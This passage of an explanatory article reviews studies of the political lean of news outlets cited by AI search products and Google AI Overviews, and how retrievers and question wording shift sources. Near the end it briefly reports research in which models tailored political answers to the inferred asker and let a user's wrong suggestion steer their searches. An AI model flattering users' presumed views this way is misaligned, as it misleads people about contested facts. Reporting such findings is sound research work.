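A preference for reliable outlets could explain another part of the shortage. For each provider, between 90% and 96% of rated news citations went to outlets that score at least 0.5 on Lin and colleagues' combined reliability score. Breitbart and the Daily Caller score below 0.5, as does the left-wing Daily Kos. Fox News scores just above it, so a cut-off at 0.5 would not remove every prominent conservative outlet.

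### Whether users prefer answers that cite certain outlets

Yang also tested whether the lean of the cited outlets affects which answer users choose. This test used 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited at least one news site and the user picked a winner. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score based on its features and turns the two scores, *a* and *b*, into a probability:

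*P*(first answer wins) = *e*ᵃ / (*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The analysis estimates how much each feature of an answer adds to its score. Longer answers won more often, but the shares of left-leaning, center, right-leaning, high-quality and low-quality news citations had no significant effect.

A result like this can rule out a large effect but not a small one. With 1,534 comparisons, the margin of error for one feature is about ±0.1 on the model's scale, even if that feature is unrelated to the others. An effect of 0.1 would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 52.5% for an answer that leads by one standard deviation on that feature.

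The same data contain effects smaller than this. Miroyan and colleagues analysed over 12,000 votes and found that users slightly preferred answers citing technology sites, blogs and forums, or social media, and slightly disliked citations of Wikipedia, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.07. If users cared as much about an outlet's politics as they did about Wikipedia, Yang's test would probably have missed the effect.

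The margin of error for lean is probably wider still. The left-leaning, center and right-leaning shares of an answer nearly always add up to 100%, so a rise in one usually means a fall in another, and their effects are hard to separate. Right-leaning links are also so rare that only a few dozen of the comparisons probably include one.

The test also combines all users, whose politics are unknown. If liberals preferred left-leaning outlets and conservatives preferred right-leaning ones, these preferences could cancel out. Users vote on the whole answer, so they may choose an answer without looking at its links. Miroyan and colleagues found that citations unrelated to the claim they accompanied helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported it (0.27 against 0.29). Users seem to like seeing links, which fits Yang's suggestion that they don't examine sources closely.

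### Newer models and later studies

OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models in Yang's data. OpenAI's four entries used GPT-4o or its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, and Google's three were Gemini 2.0 Flash and early versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. Perplexity's five entries were all Sonar models. A company can also change its search index or its instructions to the model without announcing a new version. The provider shares therefore describe the products as they were in spring 2025.

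Two later studies used models from the same generation but asked more political questions. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already checked. Yang co-authored this study, which also uses DomainDemo scores. It reports a "strong liberal bias" in the cited sources, but their scores peak at about -0.3, which is PolitiFact's own score and would count as center under Yang's earlier cut-off. PolitiFact is also an obvious source to cite for claims from its own archive, so the peak partly reflects the choice of questions.

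*Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) uses MBFC's editorial ratings and covers 24 social and political topics. Compared with Google News, GPT-4o mini favoured more right-leaning outlets and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned modestly left. This agrees with Yang's finding that Google's models cite more left-leaning outlets than OpenAI's, even though the two studies used different ratings and questions. Together, they support the order of the two providers in 2025 better than the size of the gap between them.

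*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), by Amani, Lee and colleagues, is the closest counterpart to Yang's study for newer models. They collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to 2026 models through the developer interfaces. They did not score outlets for political lean, but several of their results affect how far Yang's figures apply to today's products.

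The products still draw on very different sites. For example, Reddit and YouTube dominate the search results that ChatGPT and Grok receive, but neither appears in Claude's. The developer version of a product can also behave differently from the public one. The ten most common sites supplied 21.3% of search results in real ChatGPT conversations, but 47.8% in the developer test of GPT-5.3. The two settings also had different prompts and models, which could explain some or all of the gap. But the gap suggests that Yang's data, which also came through a developer interface, may overstate how heavily ChatGPT relied on a few outlets when the public used it.

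The models also differ in how often they search. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3 searched the web for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825, so a comparison of their citations would cover different sets of prompts.

Amani and colleagues also found that between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. A count of citations leaves out the outlets behind those claims, whose political lean could differ from that of the cited outlets.

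## AI search compared with ordinary search

Yang's *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* found that AI models in Search Arena conversations cited about 20 or more left-leaning news links for every right-leaning one. Ordinary search results might show a similar imbalance. Three research teams have compared the two by giving the same queries to Google and to AI systems, five in all. Four of the AI systems linked to a mix of outlets further right than Google's, and one linked to a mix slightly further left.

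### What audits of Google found before AI answers

Researchers began measuring the political lean of Google's results several years before Google added AI answers. According to Yang's review, audits by Robertson and colleagues in 2018 and 2023 suggest that Google tends to show more left-leaning sources, both in its search results and in the "top stories" it places among them. In 2019 Trielli and Diakopoulos found that Google's news links went mostly to a small number of popular outlets and leaned liberal. Fischer, Jaidka and Lelkes reported similar results for Google News in 2020, and AllSides also found a strong political bias in Google News.

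The tilt appeared for users with different politics and different personalisation settings, though its size varied with what they typed.

*Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) extended this work to Brazil, the UK and the US by collecting Google's News tab results for popular searches from Google Trends. In Brazil, 866 queries, only 51 of them about politics, produced 21,058 results from 1,226 outlets. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* summarises the audit as finding that Google favours a small set of outlets and leans left.

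These audits cover more than one Google product. The News tab is a page of news results within Google Search, while Google News is a separate service that gathers articles from many publishers. The main results page mixes news with other kinds of sites. A study comparing AI search with "Google" could be using any of the three, and their political lean may differ.

The audits also don't establish why Google's results lean left. Google might rank left-leaning outlets higher than equally suitable right-leaning ones. But its results would also lean left if it favoured popular outlets and the rating scheme classed most of those as left-leaning. In either case, an AI product that searches with Google's index could have the same lean.

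### Absolute and relative lean

The absolute lean of a product is its average outlet score, measured from the zero point of the rating scheme. Its relative lean is the difference between that average and the average for a baseline, using the same queries:

Relative lean = mean lean of the AI product − mean lean of the baseline

A positive result means the AI product is to the right of the baseline. In the following invented example, each source returns 100 links to rated outlets. Left-leaning outlets score -0.5, center outlets 0 and right-leaning outlets +0.5.

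| Source | Left | Center | Right | Mean lean | AI product relative to this source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI product | 40 | 45 | 15 | -0.125 | |
| Ordinary search | 50 | 40 | 10 | -0.200 | +0.075 |
| News aggregator | 30 | 50 | 20 | -0.050 | -0.075 |

The AI product cites left-leaning outlets nearly three times as often as right-leaning ones, so it leans left in absolute terms. Ordinary search links to left-leaning outlets five times as often as right-leaning ones, so the AI product is to the right of ordinary search, though it is to the left of the news aggregator. A journalist could truthfully report any of these three results, and readers who saw only the headlines would think the studies disagreed.

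Absolute lean is the better measure of whether an AI product shows its users both sides. Relative lean shows what changes when people switch to the product, but only if the baseline is what they used before. Someone who gives up a conservative news site for a chatbot will probably see more left-leaning outlets, even if the chatbot's sources lean further right than Google's.

An AI product's relative lean can also change while the product keeps citing the same outlets. For example, if Google changed its ranking so that ordinary search returned 40 left-leaning, 45 center and 15 right-leaning links, the AI product's relative lean would drop to zero.

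### AI Overviews and the results below them

Aral and colleagues compared AI Overviews with the ordinary results from the same search, so the query, location and time were identical for both. This is hard to achieve when the AI product and the search engine are separate services.

The paper's figure of 12,000 queries is rounded; the exact number in the supplement is 11,372, all in English. The team ran them in seven countries in autumn 2024, again in those seven in late summer 2025, and in another 236 in October and November 2025. For each search that produced an AI Overview, they used MBFC to classify the linked domains and calculated the shares that were left-leaning, center and right-leaning. They did the same for the first page of ordinary results, then averaged the shares across these searches.

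AI Overviews linked to significantly fewer left-leaning sources than ordinary search results did, and to significantly more center and right-leaning ones. The text gives only the direction of these differences, and a chart shows their size.

"Significantly" here doesn't necessarily mean "by a large amount", because in a sample this large even small differences are statistically significant. If the left-leaning share varies by about 40 percentage points from one search to another, and 1.5 million searches produced an AI Overview, a difference of about a tenth of a point would be significant. That calculation treats every search as independent, but the team ran the same queries in multiple countries. If the sample is instead the roughly 7,000 different queries that might produce an Overview, the difference would need to be a little over one point, which would still be too small for a user to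 notice.

MBFC had ratings for 20.8% of the domains in ordinary results and 18.7% of those in AI Overviews. Coverage is much higher in studies of news citations, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Aral and colleagues looked up every linked domain, not only news sites. Many of the unrated domains are probably shops, company pages and forums. Still, the result covers only about a fifth of the domains AI Overviews link to. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search*, an Overview links to a little over eight sites on average, so a typical one would contain only one or two rated domains.

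The queries are a bigger problem for anyone interested in political news. Aral and colleagues sorted them into seven topics:

| Topic | Queries |
|---|---:|
| Internet, technology and media | 3,421 |
| General knowledge | 2,467 |
| Business, finance and employment | 2,137 |
| Lifestyle | 2,017 |
| Health | 808 |
| Shopping | 448 |
| Covid | 74 |

None of the topics is politics, though some political questions presumably fall under general knowledge or business. The center group includes sites that MBFC labels "Pro-Science" as well as those it labels "Least Biased". If an AI Overview about back pain links to a medical site where ordinary search would have linked to a left-leaning magazine, the left-leaning share falls and the center share rises. Such replacements could explain part of the result, but not the increase in right-leaning sources.

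The difference may well be smaller for political searches. The Decoder reports on research by Kirsten and colleagues, who checked where the pages linked in AI Overviews ranked in ordinary search. On political topics, about 55% of the links were to pages in the top ten results. For product and science queries, up to 60% were to pages outside the top 100. Because users of ordinary search would see many of the political pages anyway, AI Overviews can differ less from ordinary search on politics than on other subjects, though they could still pick the more conservative pages from the top ten.

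An AI Overview appears alongside the ordinary search results. A person who reads both sees a mix of outlets from each, so the change in what they see is smaller than the difference between the two sets of outlets.

### Chatbots compared with Google News

Two other studies used political queries, with Google News as the baseline. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Marco Minici and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the companies' developer interfaces. At 8 pm every day from 15 to 21 May 2025, they asked each model for the ten latest online articles in English on each of 24 topics. About half the topics were long-running controversies such as abortion and gun control. Others were in the news at the time, including US tariffs, the Gaza war and the Polish presidential election.

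A full set of answers would contain 1,680 links per system.

| System | Links returned | Different domains |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,657 | 127 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 |

The team scored each outlet from -3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right) based on its MBFC category. The degrees of freedom in the statistical test imply that 4,570 of the 5,446 links, about 84%, had a score. The team then estimated each model's difference from Google News, controlling for topic and each link's position in the list.

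GPT-4o mini and Claude linked to outlets further right than Google News did, though Minici and colleagues describe Claude's shift as slight. Gemini linked to outlets modestly further left.

The result for Gemini is the least certain. Its *p*-value is 0.03, which means that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if Gemini and Google News leaned by the same amount. That is below the usual limit of 5%, but the team compared three models with Google News, which made it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. A common correction for three comparisons lowers the limit to about 1.7%, which Gemini's result would not meet. Gemini also returned only about half the links requested.

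The New York Times and the Guardian were less prominent in all three models' lists than in Google News. Editorial raters generally place both papers left of centre, so their lower prominence probably contributed to the rightward shift of GPT-4o mini and Claude. It can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini's list moved left even though both papers were less prominent there too.

Claude's list included more official and advocacy sites than the others, including those of the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the American Civil Liberties Union. MBFC rates some such organisations, and any rated ones would affect Claude's average. Part of the difference between Claude and Google News may therefore come from Claude linking to fewer news outlets rather than choosing more conservative ones.

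Minici and colleagues also tested whether the results changed when they described the reader to the model as rich or poor, male or female, young or old, and left-wing or right-wing, in all 16 combinations. None of these profiles significantly changed the lean of the outlets. However, every request used the same wording ("Give me the latest online news about" the topic), so the test did not measure the effect of any differences in how real conservatives and liberals word their questions.

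The links seem to have varied little by chance from one answer to the next, at least for GPT-4o mini. The team sent it requests on ten topics ten times each and compared the links. The median overlap, the number of links in both lists divided by the number in at least one, was 0.8. For two lists of ten, that means about nine links in common.

The main limitation is that the task was to list recent articles, whereas most people ask an AI search product a question and get an answer with a few links. A model that picks conservative outlets for a list of headlines won't necessarily cite them as evidence when it answers a question.

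For *The News with ChatGPT*, Kokil Jaidka and Shaz Furniturewala sent over 80,000 political queries in 11 countries to Google News and to a system they call GPT-4o News, and collected 592,008 articles. GPT-4o News had slightly lower partisanship scores than Google News.

GPT-4o News is not a version of ChatGPT that the public can use. The researchers built it from OpenAI's GPT-4o model and NewsAPI, a service that lets software search recent news articles, following a method that OpenAI published for developers. Jaidka and Furniturewala, in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, explain how it works:

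1. The system receives a question about a party's policies and achievements on an issue, such as air quality, in a particular place before the country's 2024 election.
2. GPT-4o writes five alternative search queries.
3. NewsAPI searches for all six versions, and the system removes duplicate articles.
4. GPT-4o writes a made-up answer to the question, with placeholders where names would go.
5. The system ranks the articles by how closely their titles, descriptions and opening words match the made-up answer in meaning.
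6. GPT-4o writes the final answer from the ten highest-ranked articles and links to them.

The detailed results on lean come from queries about the Democratic and Republican parties. Both systems returned mostly left-leaning outlets. GPT-4o News was close to the center on water and sanitation and on personal safety, but leaned left on the other issues. Google News was further left on most issues, whether the researchers counted the top five results or as many as 50. "Lower partisanship" in this study therefore means that GPT-4o News was closer to the center than Google News, though it still returned mostly left-leaning outlets.

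### Changing the search tool

Jaidka and Furniturewala also checked whether their system was a fair substitute for ChatGPT. They entered about 80 US queries by hand into ChatGPT's web interface, each in a new chat with memory turned off. They then ran the queries through GPT-4o with NewsAPI and through GPT-4o with Bing Search.

| How GPT-4o found articles | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | No label | Left-leaning share of labelled articles |
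|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT's web interface | 55% | 6% | 39% | 90% |
| NewsAPI | 72% | 22% | 6% | 77% |
| Bing Search | 35% | 57% | 8% | 38% |

The last column is calculated from the others. With the same language model, most articles came from left-leaning outlets when the retriever was NewsAPI and from right-leaning outlets when it was Bing. About 80 queries is a small sample, and Bing's results may have changed since. But a difference this large suggests that the retriever can matter more than the language model, and can even reverse the lean.

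Jaidka and Furniturewala conclude that NewsAPI finds somewhat more left-leaning content than ChatGPT's own search. That is true of the first column, which includes unlabelled articles. Without them, 90% of ChatGPT's articles are left-leaning, compared with 77% of NewsAPI's. As a share of all articles, left-leaning ones exceed right-leaning ones by almost the same amount in both, 49 points for ChatGPT and 50 for NewsAPI.

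The answer depends on which outlets published the unlabelled articles. The table has no center group, so these articles may come from centrist outlets as well as unrated ones. This would fit Yang's finding that OpenAI's models cite Reuters and the Associated Press unusually often. If they do include centrist outlets, ChatGPT's average would be closer to the center than one would infer from the 90% figure. If they come mostly from obscure outlets, their lean is unknown.

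The check did not include Google News, so the study shows that the researchers' own system was to the right of Google News, but not whether ChatGPT itself was.

### Which findings conflict

Yang reports a "pronounced liberal bias" in AI search citations, while Aral and colleagues report that AI search links to fewer left-leaning sources than ordinary search does. Both findings can be true, because Yang did not compare AI search with ordinary search. The result from Aral and colleagues would hold even if most of the political outlets in AI Overviews were left-leaning.

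*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* cites Jaidka and Furniturewala's work among the evidence that AI search leans left, and later describes their system as slightly less left-leaning than Google News. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader who saw only the first might assume that the system leaned further left than Google News.

The results for Google's own AI are harder to reconcile. AI Overviews were to the right of ordinary search in Aral and colleagues' data, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was to the left of Google News in Minici and colleagues' data. Both teams used MBFC ratings and measured relative lean, but they used different baselines, and ordinary search may lean further left than Google News. Both findings would be true if, for example, ordinary search had a mean of -0.30, AI Overviews -0.25, Gemini -0.22 and Google News -0.20. The studies also used different kinds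 of query, and Gemini's difference could be due to chance. Neither result supports a general claim that Google's AI moves users left or right. Testing that claim would require sending the same political queries to all four products on the same day.

In both chatbot studies, the outlets cited by OpenAI's models were, on the whole, to the right of those in Google News. This agreement is weaker than a replication, because one study used OpenAI's own web search as the retriever and the other used NewsAPI. The choice of retriever had a large effect in the 80-query check, so the two systems may have differed from Google News in the same direction for different reasons.

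Yang suggests that AI search may amplify search engines' reliance on a few outlets and their liberal bias. Comparisons with ordinary search support the first claim better than the second. For each topic, GPT-4o mini linked to about 11 different outlets over the week and Claude to about 13, compared with nearly 20 for Google News. Gemini linked to about 15, but its difference from Google News was not significant. Four of the five AI systems cited less liberal outlets than ordinary search did, and the evidence that Gemini cited more liberal ones is weak.

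Studies have also reached different conclusions about whether AI Overviews link to popular sites more often than ordinary search does. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews link to the 1,000 most popular websites more often. According to The Decoder, Kirsten and colleagues found the reverse, with only about a third of the domains in AI Overviews among the 1,000 most-visited sites, compared with 38% in ordinary search. Both teams compared AI Overviews with Google's ordinary results, so a difference in baseline can't explain the conflict. They used different queries, though, and may have used different popularity rankings. The conflict affects how to explain the lean results, because more links to the most popular sites would favour large national outlets, while fewer would leave more room for small partisan ones.

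## How the topic and wording of a question change the sources

A comparison between AI search and ordinary search may hold only for the queries used, because a question's topic or wording can affect the political lean of its sources.

Some subjects get more coverage from outlets on one side of the political spectrum. If conservative outlets published twice as many articles about border crossings as liberal ones, a product that picked relevant articles at random would cite conservative outlets twice as often, whoever was asking. Wording also affects the sources, because a retriever looks for pages that resemble the query. Outlets on the left and right tend to choose different terms, so someone who asks about "illegal aliens" may get different pages from someone who asks about "undocumented immigrants". Liberals and conservatives could therefore get different sources on the same subject if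 they word their questions differently.

### Subjects and politicians' names

Most of the evidence on how a question's topic affects the sources comes from conventional search engines. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization* (2025) found that Google and Bing returned more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets, and that the gap tended to be wider for searches about individuals than for searches about topics. For searches about topics, Mojeek and Yandex returned nearly twice as many right-leaning outlets as left-leaning ones. All four engines presumably had much the same coverage to draw on, so the available coverage can't be the only thing that determines the lean of the results.

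Two studies of the 2024 US election campaign tested politicians' names and reached opposite results. In *Search engines in polarized media environment*, Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025) searched Google and Bing for names such as "donald trump" and "kamala harris" and neutral phrases such as "elections united states". Roughly half of the news links went to left-leaning outlets whatever the query, but the share going to right-leaning outlets was about ten percentage points higher for Republican names than for Democratic ones.

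For *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025), Poudel and Weninger added "Trump" or "Biden" to 57 debate topics and searched the news sections of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Adding "Trump" moved the results towards left-leaning outlets, but adding "Biden" made no significant difference.

Both teams used MBFC ratings, so the rating scheme is unlikely to explain the conflict, but the form of the queries might. A search for Trump alone finds general coverage, while a search for Trump and abortion may find many articles that criticise his position, and left-leaning outlets probably publish more of those. Poudel and Weninger similarly suggest that partisan outlets write more about their opponents than about their allies. They also consider whether search engines try to balance a slanted query.

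Adding a politician's name to a question mainly changes its subject. Liberals search for Trump too, so neither study shows what happens when a conservative asks a question.

### How a retriever matches a question to a page

Older retrievers match words. BM25, a standard formula, gives a page a higher score if it contains the query's words, especially rare ones. Dense retrievers compare meanings. A neural network turns the query and each page into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its developers train it to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. The retriever ranks pages by cosine similarity, which for a query *q* and a page *d* is:

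Similarity = (*q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ) / (length of *q* × length of *d*)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. The first measures how much a text is about the minimum wage, and the second runs from poverty (negative) to job losses (positive). All the vectors below have a length of 1, so the similarity equals the numerator of the formula.

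| Query | Article on job losses (0.8, 0.6) | Article on poverty (0.8, -0.6) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mentions job losses (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.60 |

Both articles are about the minimum wage, but the one on job losses ranks well above the other for the second query. If conservative outlets write more articles about those job losses, the results will lean further right. Real embeddings have a thousand or more numbers, and a single number rarely has such a clear meaning.

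### Left and right wordings of the same story

Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, measured how much political wording changes what a retriever returns. They used about 17,000 news articles that AllSides had labelled left, center or right and grouped by story. They kept only stories with equal numbers of left and right articles.

The paired test used a sample of 1,000 stories. A language model listed the angles in each story's center article, such as economics, fairness or crime. For each angle, it wrote one query that a left-leaning reader might type and one that a right-leaning reader might type, which produced 3,723 pairs. For example, one story was about a proposal to raise the US minimum wage to $10.10. On fairness, the left-leaning query asks whether the increase would be a fair way to reduce inequality and lift nearly a million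 people out of poverty. The right-leaning query asks whether it would distribute job losses unfairly and eliminate about 500,000 jobs.

The team also collected real questions from two Reddit forums, r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives. People of any politics can post in either forum, so the team used two language models to classify each poster's politics from the body of the post, and kept only the posts on which the models agreed. That left 1,327 questions from liberals and 1,225 from conservatives. The retrievers received only the question in each post's title.

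For each query, the team calculated the lean of the top ten articles:

Lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

They then subtracted the average for left-leaning queries from the average for right-leaning ones. The difference can range from -2 to +2, and a positive number means that queries tend to return articles that share their political lean.

| Retriever | Paired queries | Reddit questions |
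|---|---:|---:|
| BGE-large | +0.027 | +0.109 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | +0.023 | +0.069 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +0.025 | +0.186 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | +0.023 | +0.103 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | +0.045 | +0.136 |
| BM25 | +0.043 | +0.195 |

All 12 differences are positive and statistically significant, but those for the paired queries are small. Replacing one left-leaning article in the top ten with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so a difference of 0.023 equals one such replacement in about every nine pairs, and 0.045 equals one in every four or five.

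The Reddit differences look larger partly because Tang and colleagues calculated them only from articles that two language models judged relevant. Most lists had no relevant articles, and those that did typically had two, so one article could change the score a lot. When all ten articles were counted, the difference was between about 0.02 and 0.06 for the dense retrievers and close to zero for BM25. The liberals and conservatives on Reddit also asked about different topics, so these figures combine the effects of topic and wording.

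Changing the search tool can matter far more. In Jaidka and Furniturewala's check of about 80 queries, replacing NewsAPI with Bing changed the right-leaning share minus the left-leaning share by 0.72, about 16 times the largest paired difference. The comparison is rough because the two studies searched different articles.

Shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain the paired results. Tang and colleagues scored each query by how typical its words were of left-leaning or right-leaning queries, then estimated the difference for pairs whose words were equally partisan. The difference was still between 0.018 and 0.038, and significant for every retriever. A simple classifier could also usually identify which side a query was written for from its embedding. The dense retrievers therefore seem to respond to a question's viewpoint as well as its words. On Reddit, however, the same adjustment left no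 significant difference for BGE-large or Qwen3.

Tang and colleagues call this a bias and warn that it could contribute to polarisation, but some of it may be good retrieval. The two minimum-wage queries concern the same story and angle, but one is about poverty and the other about jobs. A user who asks about job losses ought to get articles about job losses, even if more of them come from right-leaning outlets. To separate bias from good retrieval, a study would need queries that are worded differently but seek the same fact.

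### From a retriever to a finished product

The retriever test shows that a question's wording can change which sources are retrieved before a language model writes anything, even when both sides have published the same number of articles. It doesn't show how large the effect is in ChatGPT search or an AI Overview, which search a much larger and less balanced collection and may rank pages by more than similarity. The model also selects which of the retrieved pages to cite.

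The model that writes the answer usually writes the search queries too. It could remove most of the effect of a loaded question by turning it into a neutral search, or increase that effect by repeating the user's assumption in several searches.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports that models differ in how much a question's wording changes their search results. Xiao and Yu gave models questions about invented people and events, and a tool for searching a small collection of invented documents. In one test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. The share of runs in which the search results included any evidence against the suggestion fell by 55.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 41 points for its GPT-5.6 Sol. For the four Claude models with usable results, it changed by two points at most.

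The questions weren't political and the tool matched keywords, so these figures can't be applied to news searches, but they suggest that the same partisan question could change one company's sources much more than another's. Telling the two OpenAI models to look for evidence against their leading answer, or to read both sides, improved their accuracy and helped them find or open the opposing documents. A company's hidden instructions to its model may therefore affect how much the user's wording matters.

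### Neutral questions before two elections

Neutrally worded queries can still return politically unbalanced results. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied the weeks before the European Parliament election of June 2024 and the US presidential election that November. They programmed browsers to type, scroll and wait like human users, and to enter queries such as "european parliament elections" and "who should I vote for US elections 2024" into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo.

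The simulated users were in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal for the European election, and in 15 places in the US for the American one, seven leaning Republican and eight leaning Democratic. The team collected 4,358 pages of search results, plus 205 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, and ChatGPT, which in this study could not.

Damião and colleagues counted the parties, politicians and political issues that appeared in headlines, web addresses and chatbot answers, but did not rate the outlets. They compared the counts with polls, earlier election results and news coverage. For the US, they also used surveys to classify issues by whether Republican or Democratic voters considered them more important.

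In the European results, the radical right's share of Google's political mentions was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of media coverage. ChatGPT also overrepresented the radical right relative to the polls, but not relative to media coverage. In the US, Google mentioned the two parties about equally often, but 83% of the issues in its results matter more to Republican voters, or 62% excluding the economy. The other search engines were more balanced, and Copilot's mix of issues was close to Bing's.

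These results do not show that Google prefers right-wing outlets. Makhortykh and colleagues studied Google before the same US election and found that it returned more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets, even for neutral queries. Both findings can be true, because left-leaning newspapers also write about issues that Republicans care about, and a critical article about a far-right party still mentions the party. Damião and colleagues acknowledge that many of the mentions may be negative or come from left-leaning sources.

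The study used only neutral queries, so it cannot show how left-leaning or right-leaning wording would change the sources. Its chatbot results are less certain than its search results because they are based on so few answers, and some of the chatbots' replies were refusals.

### One question in three wordings

No one seems to have published an audit that asks a live AI search product the same political questions in left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral wording, then rates the outlets it cites. The closest study is by Poudel and Weninger, but they tested ordinary news search and changed the question by adding a name.

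Studies of AI search have mostly varied things other than the topic and wording of the question. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) uses progressive, conservative and neutral user profiles, but its questions are politically neutral. Minici and colleagues also vary the profile and keep the wording the same. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) takes political topics from AllSides and adds questions that Google suggests under "People Also Ask". *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) uses one template to ask what each US politician on a list is known for.

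An audit of wording could start with a question like this:

| Wording | Question |
|---|---|
| Neutral | How would a $15 federal minimum wage affect jobs at small businesses? |
| Left-leaning | How would a long-overdue $15 living wage affect jobs at small businesses? |
| Right-leaning | How would a $15 government wage mandate affect jobs at small businesses? |

All three versions of the question ask about jobs at small businesses, begin with "how" and have 12 words. If the left-leaning version asked about poverty instead, a change in the sources could come from the subject rather than the wording. People with different politics often ask about different things, so a separate test could vary the subject too. That test would be closer to real use but wouldn't isolate the effect of wording.

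The researchers would also have to use the same version of the product, the same location and a new conversation each time, and send the three questions at almost the same moment. They would need to repeat each question, because answers vary by chance. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) notes that when search is on, developers can't set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. If the neutral question got different outlets each time, a single comparison with the right-leaning version would mean very little.

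If outlets are scored -1, 0 or +1 for political lean, researchers would need roughly 500 questions in each wording for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.045, the largest in the paired retriever test. For a difference of 0.023, they would need about 1,900. These estimates assume that each answer cites three rated news outlets, that about a quarter of those outlets lean left and almost none lean right, and that the links vary independently.

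The slant of an answer should be scored separately from the slant of its sources, because a search product might change its answer to suit the person asking while citing exactly the same outlets. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models changed their political answers in this way, and moved about eight times as far for a conservative Republican as for a progressive Democrat. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 found opposing evidence just as often after a wrong suggestion, but its accuracy fell by 15 percentage points.

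The neutral version of the question shows which wording changes the sources. If the left-leaning and neutral questions led to the same outlets and the right-leaning one led to more conservative outlets, the average lean would depend on how many users asked right-leaning questions. If all three led to the same mostly left-leaning outlets, wording could not explain the lean, though the subject might.

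### When Google shows an AI Overview

The topic and form of a question also affect whether a search produces any AI citations. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked how often an Overview appeared for 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026.

| Type of search | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---:|
| All searches | 13.7% |
| Politics | 7.5% |
| Law and government | 9.6% |
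| Health | 26.6% |
| Science | 39.9% |
| Questions | 64.7% |
| Other searches, such as keywords | 9.5% |

Google says it limits Overviews on sensitive and fast-changing topics. That fits the low rate for politics, but health is also sensitive and gets Overviews at about twice the average rate. Questions beginning with "how" got an Overview 84.3% of the time, compared with 47.9% for "who" and 39.8% for "did". Longer searches were also more likely to get an Overview, even if they weren't questions.

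Someone who asks how a higher minimum wage would affect jobs is much more likely to see an AI Overview than someone who types "minimum wage", who may see only ordinary results. The 7.5% rate for politics is an average over trending searches, most of which are probably keywords, so the rate for full political questions may well be higher.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* reports that Google showed an Overview for 4.8% of searches that had begun trending in the past five days and for 12.7% of older ones. A study of Overviews will therefore underrepresent searches about breaking stories.

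How often Google shows an AI Overview depends heavily on which searches researchers choose. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), Google returned an Overview for 97% of 499 English queries, and for at least 90% in every topic. A study with queries like these would include many Overviews that users who type short keywords seldom see.

Wording may also affect how often an AI Overview appears. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), a study of questions about pregnancy and baby care, Overviews appeared for 76% of positively worded questions, 86% of neutral ones and 87% of negative ones. Google also generated some Overviews that it did not show, and these often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content. An audit of political wording should therefore report how often each version of a question gets an AI answer. If Google withheld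 Overviews mainly from questions worded in one political direction, comparing only the Overviews that appeared would miss part of the effect of wording.

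## Why some outlets are cited more: access, licences and the model's own judgement

The outlets that an AI search product cites may lean left or right for reasons that have little to do with the user's question. An outlet may block an AI company's crawler, or sell the company a licence to use its articles. The language model may also favour some outlets when it chooses which retrieved pages to cite. There is good evidence that outlets lose visitors when they block crawlers, and controlled experiments show that an outlet's name can affect whether a model cites it. No one seems to have tested whether licences increase citations.

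### Which outlets block AI crawlers

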